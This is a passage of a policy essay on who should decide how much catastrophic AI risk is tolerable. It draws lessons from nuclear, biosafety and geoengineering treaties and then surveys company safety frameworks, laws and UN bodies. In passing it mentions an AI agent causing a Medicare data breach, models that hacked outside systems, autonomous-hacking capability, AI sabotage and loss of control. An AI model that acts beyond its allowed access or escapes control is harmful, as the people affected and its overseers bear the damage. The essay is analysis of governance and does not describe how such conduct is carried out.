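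A country that lawfully refuses a hazard may still be exposed to it. Mexico stopped approving the planting of genetically modified maize in 1998, but in 2001 scientists reported finding engineered genes in traditional maize in the state of Oaxaca. The genes probably came from American grain that Mexico imported for food but that farmers could also plant. Advance informed agreement would not have applied to these imports, because it doesn't cover grain sold for food.

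National control could work for many of AI's ordinary harms. One country could refuse a medical chatbot that its regulator found unreliable while its neighbour allowed it. But refusing a system does little to protect a country from a worldwide catastrophe. In the three-country example, if Country A refused to import B's system, the expected loss for each of its people would rise from 5.5 units to 10 on A's own estimate of the danger, because they would give up the benefits and still bear the whole risk.

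### The source country decides after consulting its neighbours

For hazards that import controls cannot stop, such as radioactive dust, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted rules that place duties on the country where the danger starts. These rules, the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001), cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad through their physical consequences. They apply even when a disaster is improbable, so a government still has duties to its neighbours if a reactor is unlikely to melt down.

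The source country must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. Operators need its permission to start, and it must assess the possible harm abroad before granting permission. If it finds a significant risk, it sends its assessment and technical information to the countries likely to be affected and waits up to six months for their replies. Any of them can then ask for consultations.

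The source country and the affected country must seek a fair balance of interests. They consider how dangerous the activity is, how much the source country would gain, whether it has alternatives and who would pay for prevention. They also consider the standards the affected country applies at home, so a country that runs its own reactors badly would find it hard to demand much higher standards from a neighbour. If the talks fail, the source country may go ahead, but it must take its neighbours' interests into account. A country that received no warning can demand an explanation and then consultations. If asked during those consultations, the source country must, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

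These articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023). A binding treaty with a similar procedure has existed since 1991, mainly among European countries. It is the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2017), usually called the Espoo Convention.

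The Espoo Convention gives a role to people in affected countries as well as to their governments. The source country must give the public in affected areas abroad the same opportunity to take part as it gives its own public. It must take "due account" of their comments and give reasons for its decision. This is one of the weaker forms of influence that supporters of the all-affected principle propose, since foreigners can comment but not vote. If two governments disagree about whether serious harm is likely, either can refer the question to a commission of inquiry. The commission only gives advice, and the affected country has no veto.

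Belarus tested the convention by building a nuclear plant at Ostrovets. According to PISM, a Polish research institute, the plant is several kilometres from Lithuania and about 50 kilometres from its capital, Vilnius. In an advisory referendum in 2012, most Lithuanian voters had rejected a new nuclear plant in their own country. Some may have objected to the cost rather than the danger, but the Ostrovets plant exposed Lithuanians to the same kind of risk without giving them a vote.

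In June 2014, the parties to the Espoo Convention decided that Belarus had broken the convention when it began building its nuclear plant. They asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and seek an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Mitev (2014) reported in *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*. Construction continued. In February 2019, the parties concluded that Belarus had mentioned alternative sites but had not given enough information to justify its choice of site, according to Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention contained no standard for "sufficient" information and that nobody had explained what was missing. An AI treaty with an equally vague duty to inform would invite the same dispute.

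The plant started producing power in November 2020. Lithuania sent a note of protest and stopped buying electricity from Belarus, according to Euroradio's *Lithuania stops purchasing electricity from Belarus*. Latvia and Estonia joined the embargo, and Belarus's planned exports did not materialise, according to Centrum Balticum's *BSR Policy Briefing 6 2022* (2022). Belarus still benefited from the plant, having cut its use of Russian gas by almost 4 billion cubic metres by the time the second reactor went online in 2023, according to OSW (2023), a research centre in Warsaw.

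In December 2023, the parties unanimously reaffirmed that Belarus had violated the Espoo Convention and noted that it had made too little progress, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). The embargo had cost Belarus money, but the reactors were still running. In October 2026, Lithuania trained staff 30 kilometres from the plant to respond to radioactive contamination, as Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026) reports.

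The convention's review committee has also found France in breach for extending the life of its Tricastin 1 reactor without the required assessment. Campaign groups quoted in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026) said that France intended to block a formal finding when the parties met in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026. They counted 13 more French extensions that the committee considers in breach. The groups oppose nuclear power and have an interest in presenting the case starkly, but a breach by a democracy with friendly neighbours suggests that the problem is not limited to Belarus, an authoritarian state with poor relations with its western neighbours.

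The Espoo Convention could not cover a worldwide AI catastrophe as it stands. It excludes exclusively global effects, and it applies to harm that physically originates in another country, which may not describe harm from a program that copies itself between servers. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, signed the convention but never ratified it. China cannot join yet, because countries outside UNECE's region must wait for Armenia and the United Kingdom to ratify an amendment, according to the Council of the European Union.

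The procedure would be easier to adapt than the treaty. Before authorising a system far more capable than existing ones, the developer's government could send a risk assessment to every other government and wait six months for replies. Developers would object that a rival outside the treaty could overtake them in that time. Developers could also withhold a lot of information, since both sets of rules have exceptions for national security and industrial secrets.

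A duty to report accidents would be less of a burden. Under the 2001 articles, the source country must warn affected countries of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only weeks or months later. A prompt warning would have let Australian officials check sooner what the agent had done, though it would not have prevented the breach.

### Restraint in exchange for access

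The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) gives cautious countries something in return for the risk they bear, which consultation alone does not. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. They keep the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and countries with the technology agree to help them. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep theirs for the time being. In exchange, all parties, including these five, must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

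The treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But limiting the number of nuclear powers is different from limiting the danger each one poses. A war between two of the original five could devastate countries that had fully complied with the treaty.

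The duty to disarm has no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. The remaining weapons could still destroy much of civilisation, and their owners are renewing them. In June 2026, NATO defence ministers agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear deterrent, according to LRT's *NATO breaks 19-year silence on nuclear deterrence as allies pledge modernisation* (2026).

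Delay matters because a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.5% in each year since the treaty took effect in 1970, the total risk over 56 years would have been

1 − 0.995^56 ≈ 24%.

Nobody knows the true annual risk. But a country might accept a 0.5% risk for one year in return for an orderly disarmament and still refuse a 24% risk. Without a deadline, it cannot tell which risk it has agreed to.

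Many non-nuclear countries decided that the bargain had failed them. The International Court of Justice had advised unanimously in 1996 that the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament included a duty to conclude the negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, went to the same court in 2014 to enforce that duty. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight over the case against the United Kingdom, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it. The court held that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed the case, so it did not rule on disarmament.

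Other governments took the argument to a series of conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. Austria's summary of the 2014 conference in Vienna concluded that even a low probability of a nuclear explosion was unacceptable because the consequences would be catastrophic. This is a judgment about tolerance, so better estimates of the probability would not rebut it. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in 2021, but it binds only countries that join, and no nuclear-armed country has.

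The nuclear powers reply that deterrence prevents wars, so giving up their weapons could make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, a cautious country should want them to keep at least some. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the facts, but only the nuclear powers can act on their view of them. The vote of 122 to 1 among the countries taking part did not change the danger.

Benefit sharing for AI rests on a similar exchange, but most countries have less to offer in return than some did when the nuclear bargain was made. In 1968, countries such as Sweden and West Germany could have built a bomb, so their agreement not to build one reduced a real risk. Few countries could build the most advanced AI, so the rest would give up little by agreeing not to. An AI treaty that only discouraged newcomers would not reduce the danger from the existing leaders. For that, the leaders would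 have to accept limits that inspectors could check, with dates for meeting them. The non-proliferation treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only those they volunteer for.

### One country could act for all

A single country could also change the climate for everyone through *solar geoengineering*, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Weitzman designed his voting rule for this problem. Cooling would reduce some of the harm from climate change but could also alter rainfall, and a country that suffered a drought could not opt out of the cooling. It could not safely demand an immediate stop either, because the warming that the cooling had offset would return within years.

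*Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about several ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air and about reflecting sunlight (solar geoengineering). People in the Global South saw more benefits in these technologies and supported them more than people in the Global North did. They were also younger on average, felt more urgency about climate change and considered themselves more vulnerable to it, which helped to explain the difference, particularly for solar geoengineering.

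People in the Global South were also more likely to fear that the technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that solar geoengineering would distribute risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. The pattern resembles attitudes to AI in countries where excitement and nervousness are both high. Most respondents knew little about the subject before the survey.

Their governments have not necessarily taken the same view. In 2023, African environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The ministers may have misjudged their publics, or the survey may have missed people who would agree with them. The two positions are also compatible, since someone can want a cooler planet and still object to a few powerful countries controlling the temperature. The survey therefore does not prove that Africa consents to geoengineering.

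No binding treaty settles who may decide to use geoengineering. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 that geoengineering which might affect biodiversity should wait for adequate science, except for small studies. That decision has no legal force, and the United States is not a party to the convention. A 1977 treaty bans altering the environment as a weapon but allows it for peaceful purposes, so a government that cooled the planet to protect its harvests could claim a peaceful purpose.

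Governments have failed to agree even on studying geoengineering together. In 2019, Switzerland and several other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission a report on geoengineering and its governance, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the plan. In 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts on solar geoengineering but had to withdraw the proposal. Some governments feared that an official study would make the technology respectable, and others did not want the United Nations to restrict research. A scientific panel on AI risk could be just as hard to create if both cautious and permissive governments distrust it.

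Two small experiments show that the power to stop a test depends heavily on where the equipment is. Researchers at Harvard planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, although it would have released no particles. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. Mexico announced the following January that it would ban such experiments. The start-up moved its launches to the United States, where a Mexican ban has no effect.

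Solar geoengineering is the closest of these hazards to catastrophic AI risk, because border controls would not work and one actor could decide for everyone. It is easier to govern in some respects, because other countries could probably detect the aircraft needed for a large programme, and the particles would fall out of the sky within a year or two if the flights ended. Other countries might not detect a dangerous AI system before it caused harm, and they might not be able to withdraw it afterwards.

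### What a cautious country can bargain with

| Rules | Who decides | What the cautious country can do | What the tolerant country gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO food agreement and Cartagena Protocol | The importing country | Refuse the product, usually after a risk assessment | Sales in that market |
| 2001 articles and Espoo Convention | The source country | Demand information, comment and consult | Some time and secrecy, but not the project |
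| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Each nuclear power, over its own weapons | Use peaceful technology, press for disarmament and join the 2017 ban | Some control over civilian technology, plus a promise to negotiate |
| Solar geoengineering (no settled rule) | Whoever is able to act | Ban launches at home and protest | Nothing by law |

In these disputes, control over something the other side wanted mattered more than the legal right to object. The EU could offer American farmers a larger share of its beef market. Lithuania and its neighbours could refuse to buy electricity that Belarus had hoped to sell them. Sweden controlled the launch site. The Marshall Islands had only a legal argument, and the court never ruled on its substance.

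Leverage over AI is just as uneven. Taiwan makes the chips, and the EU could make access to its market conditional on safety rules. Neither Kenya nor Bolivia has comparable leverage alone, but a large group of such countries could withhold customers, data or recognition of a treaty that the leading countries wanted. The threat would work only if a developer stood to lose more from it than from delay, which is hard to achieve when a company expects the first advanced system to bring it enormous profits.

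Countries can also give up leverage by making a treaty permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons could have insisted on another fixed term, with renewal depending on progress towards disarmament. Instead, they agreed to make the treaty permanent in return for further political promises. Governments that offer restraint or market access in an AI treaty could keep more bargaining power by having it expire every few years unless the leading developers had met their safety obligations.

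## Who sets the tolerated level of AI risk today

No treaty limits how much risk of catastrophe an AI developer may create. In practice, the executives of a few companies decide when a system is safe enough to train or release. Governments could overrule them, but most laws let the companies choose the level of risk, and the international bodies that discuss AI have no power to change it.

### How companies turn tests into decisions

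A developer's *safety framework* lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. For example, staff might test whether a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it can, the company can usually still release the model, but only with added safeguards, such as filters on its answers and stronger protection against theft of its weights.

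OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model with *Critical* capability could introduce new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. Company leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, after an internal safety group advises them.

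OpenAI's Astra model was a test case for these rules in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the still unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release.

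OpenAI was changing its rules at the same time. In mid-August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: Astra's test results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that a company can rewrite just as a model reaches it.

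Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types that could do as much damage as COVID-19, sabotage by the AI itself, and AI that can do the work of large research teams. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report in which it must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks in this way is close to the rule of adding up everyone's expected gains and losses, but one company makes all the estimates.

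Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A strong argument for safety could leave a 1% chance of disaster or a 0.01% chance. The *Risk Management Framework* that Elon Musk's company xAI published in 2025 allows a release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it should refuse and is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. These are pass marks for a model's behaviour, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of catastrophe.

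A company can choose the maximum risk it will accept without being able to measure the actual risk precisely. Publishing that maximum would let people who would accept less know that they disagree. The companies have a reasonable excuse for not giving a figure, since any figure would rest on guesswork. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

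### The risk a company adds

Anthropic's earlier policies promised more than its current one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

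In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a list of what it will do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list of what the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally, because if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its closest competitors have shown that they can contain the risk. In a close race against careless rivals, it promises only to consider a pause.

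The policy also allows a *marginal risk analysis*, which considers how much risk the company adds to what other developers already impose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic builds a system and 9.5% if it leaves the field to others. The condition for going ahead when refusal leaves a risk of *q* was

(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ (*p* − *q*)*L*,

so here the benefit must be at least 0.005/0.9, or about 0.6%, of the loss. If all developers had to decide jointly whether to create the 10% risk, the benefit would have to be at least 0.1/0.9, or 11% of the loss. Looking only at its own contribution therefore lets a company proceed for a benefit one-twentieth as large. The company should also count only the benefits it adds, since rivals who would create most of the danger would probably supply most of the medicines too.

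Anthropic has put some limits on this reasoning. If it plays a major role in a decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that decision. The Trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake. The risk report must also describe the danger from the industry as a whole. These rules make the reasoning harder to abuse, but they don't reduce the 10% risk that everyone faces.

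### A voluntary delay

Anthropic has also slowed down when its policy did not require it. In November 2026 it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with its makers' intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's head, as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

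Nobody outside Anthropic could have ordered or extended this delay. It is also weak evidence of how much risk Amodei would accept. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Under the simple acceptance formula, a person who accepted that risk for everyone would have to value the benefits at between a ninth and a third of the loss. By comparison, half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a risk of 1%.

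But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and a cautious Australian may therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and only partly about how much danger is tolerable.

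### Who can object from outside

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision about a model. The company must commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that could automate AI research leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. Anthropic has also begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

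Employees can also object, with mixed results. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation that Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most people never get such a warning. Investors who dislike the risk can decline to buy the shares, but they will still be exposed to it.

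Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Such a company could be sincere about safety and still set its limit on risk at a level that lets its business survive. Critics can't check whether it has done this, because it hasn't said what its limit is.

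### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to state how much AI risk they consider acceptable. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which include AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier above what its current model has reached. It must then explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by these criteria.

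The company therefore still chooses the level, and it need not state that level as a probability. But the code lets a public authority challenge the choice. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No Kenyan or Australian authority has comparable power over American developers. However, the Act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover a dangerous system that a developer uses only internally in California.

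A company can also keep its own risk standard separate from the one it uses for Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU law, while the Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.

American law requires AI developers to disclose how they manage risk more than it requires them to limit it. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it sets no maximum risk. GovAI notes that company frameworks such as Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators made a voluntary practice mandatory but let the companies decide the most important part, which is how much risk to accept.

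The federal government asks for less. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

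China's government has more direct control over releases. Under 2023 rules, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers be acceptable and that the model refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. These requirements mostly concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. Yao also describes a revised AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends precautions. Chinese regulators could stop a model that criticised the Communist Party more easily than American regulators could stop one that helped with hacking. However, neither country has published the chance of catastrophe it would tolerate.

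### International bodies without the power to decide

Several bodies give other countries a place to discuss AI. Tanner and colleagues describe most of them. The newest proposal, from British prime minister Andy Burnham, is for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

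| Body or proposal | Members | Powers | Catastrophic risk | Access for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Publishes evidence | Warns that methods of control lag behind capability | Says countries need the capacity to shape AI, not only to use it |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies and researchers taking part | Discusses, but does not negotiate | Safety is one of four themes | The AI divide is another |
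| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Promotes cooperation | Not its main purpose | Central to its purpose |
| G7 summit in Évian | Seven rich democracies and the EU, plus invited countries | Issues declarations | Leaders discussed sharing reports of incidents | India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt joined the talks |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | None yet | Would cover human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Would cover beneficial use |

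The UN panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report in July 2026. The panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of danger is clear. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. It is sensible to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to tolerate it, but another body then has to make that decision.

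The Global Dialogue can't set a tolerated level of AI risk in its present form. Camelli and de Mooij explain that the UN designed it to exchange views, not to draft treaties, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. It meets for two days a year. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and its current mandate covers only one more, in New York in May 2027. Its strength is that it is open to everyone, including the 118 countries that take no part in other international initiatives on AI governance.

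China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Chinese officials expect to base it in Shanghai. They present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, not as a regulator. Yao calls it a platform for the Global South and argues that governments should agree on clear red lines for security. A Chinese-led organisation would have some influence over Chinese developers if Beijing wanted it to, but probably none over American ones.

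In June, the United States and 34 partner countries signed a statement in favour of using AI for economic growth. That month, the heads of several AI companies also joined the G7 leaders for lunch in Évian to discuss regulation. In July, executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic joined presidents on a new UN-backed commission on access to AI. Poor countries can gain useful contacts from such meetings, but the people who create the risk are better represented at them than most of the people who bear it.

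The Manchester Compact could give catastrophic risk more prominence than any of these. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. It is unclear whether a compact would restrain anyone, since the G20 works by consensus and the United States and China would both have to agree. Most African countries would be represented only through the African Union's single seat. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may not soon set an example with a binding law of its own.

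### What governments of the Global South ask for

Governments of poorer countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese proposal at the UN for help in building AI capacity. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which African governments endorsed in Kigali in 2025, proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, training and local companies. The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, declared the same year that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Yao adds that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI, and that his government plans to invest about $4 billion of its own.

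Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments included rich ones, so the preference for capacity-building isn't purely a Global South view. Ranking safety second also doesn't mean dismissing it. Still, a diplomat who read only the governments' answers would underestimate how much other groups worry about safety.

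The governments' requests for computing power and training match part of public opinion in these countries, since people in India, Indonesia and Nigeria tend to expect AI to bring economic benefits. The public's concern about AI and support for regulating it are harder to find in the official statements. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, most Indians told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, and Gillespie and colleagues found majority support for international regulation in every country they studied.

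Kenya can do little to make an American model safer, but it can train engineers and negotiate for cheaper access, so its diplomats may have good reasons to spend their effort on those goals. Their silence about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of a high risk tolerance. If a government asks only for computing power, others could later treat its request as agreement to the risk. The government could avoid this by asking for access and a published limit on risk in the same statement.

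### Strong public buy-in

A campaign organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 proposed giving the public a direct role. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories also included five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser. Tens of thousands of others have signed.

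The statement doesn't define the public. The institute's accompanying poll covered only American adults, who make up about 4% of the people a catastrophe would affect. If buy-in meant a majority of the world's population, Americans could all oppose superintelligence and be outvoted. If buy-in meant a majority in every country, a few hundred thousand people in Iceland could block superintelligence. Applying the test separately in each country would be worse, because it could lift the ban only where people are enthusiastic, though everyone would share the risk.

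"Strong" is equally open to interpretation. In the institute's poll, 30% of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they never changed their minds, a simple majority would require approval from 50/70, or 71%, of everyone else, and a two-thirds majority would require 95%. Weitzman's rule would require a three-quarters majority if going too far were three times as bad as holding back. That majority would be impossible to reach, so the ban would be permanent in the United States even if every scientist called the technology safe.

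The result could also depend on how public opinion is measured. American support for a ban varies greatly with the alternative offered, and a company with enough money could advertise heavily before the crucial poll. A deliberative poll would be fairer, but the organisers would still need to specify how long the approval lasts, since people who accepted a 0.1% risk might withdraw their consent if new evidence raised the estimate to 3%.

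Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to carry out such a ban, but it would give the public little control. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². These limits are a proxy for an acceptable level of danger, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need. An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other countries with significant power or leverage could join later. Scher and colleagues think this arrangement reflects who holds power and lets the council adapt quickly, but most of the world's public would have no representative at first.

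### The fear of less careful developers

The main objection to waiting for public approval is that someone else won't wait. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" for reasons that apply to the 2025 statement, though he wasn't replying to it. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slower progress but warns that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

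Requiring public buy-in strengthens this objection, because it would restrain democracies more than other states. An American government that ignored a clear majority could lose an election, while the Chinese government could simply announce that its public approved. The excitement Ipsos recorded in China would make that claim look plausible.

Supporters of a ban accept that it would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would track AI chips and prohibit clusters of more than 16 advanced ones outside monitored facilities. The dispute is therefore about whether such an agreement would hold. Scher and colleagues admit that maintaining it could become harder as developers learn to do more with less computing.

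Suppose a careful developer would create a 5% chance of catastrophe and a careless one a 15% chance. If a ban holds, the risk is close to zero, and if it collapses, the careless developer gets there first. With a probability *f* of collapse, the ban is safer when

15% × *f* < 5%,

or when *f* is less than one third. Someone who expects secret projects to succeed half the time should prefer to let the careful developer continue, and someone who trusts the inspectors should prefer the ban. The calculation leaves out the benefits that a ban would delay, and it takes for granted that the developer in the lead is the careful one. Every company in the race has an interest in believing that about itself.

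Amodei instead proposes that democratic governments and companies control the pace of AI together, while the United States seeks safety agreements with China and keeps restricting China's access to chips. This could reduce the risk sooner than a worldwide ban because fewer countries would have to agree. But a democracy such as Kenya, which has no leading developers, would have nothing to slow down and probably little influence over how fast the others went.
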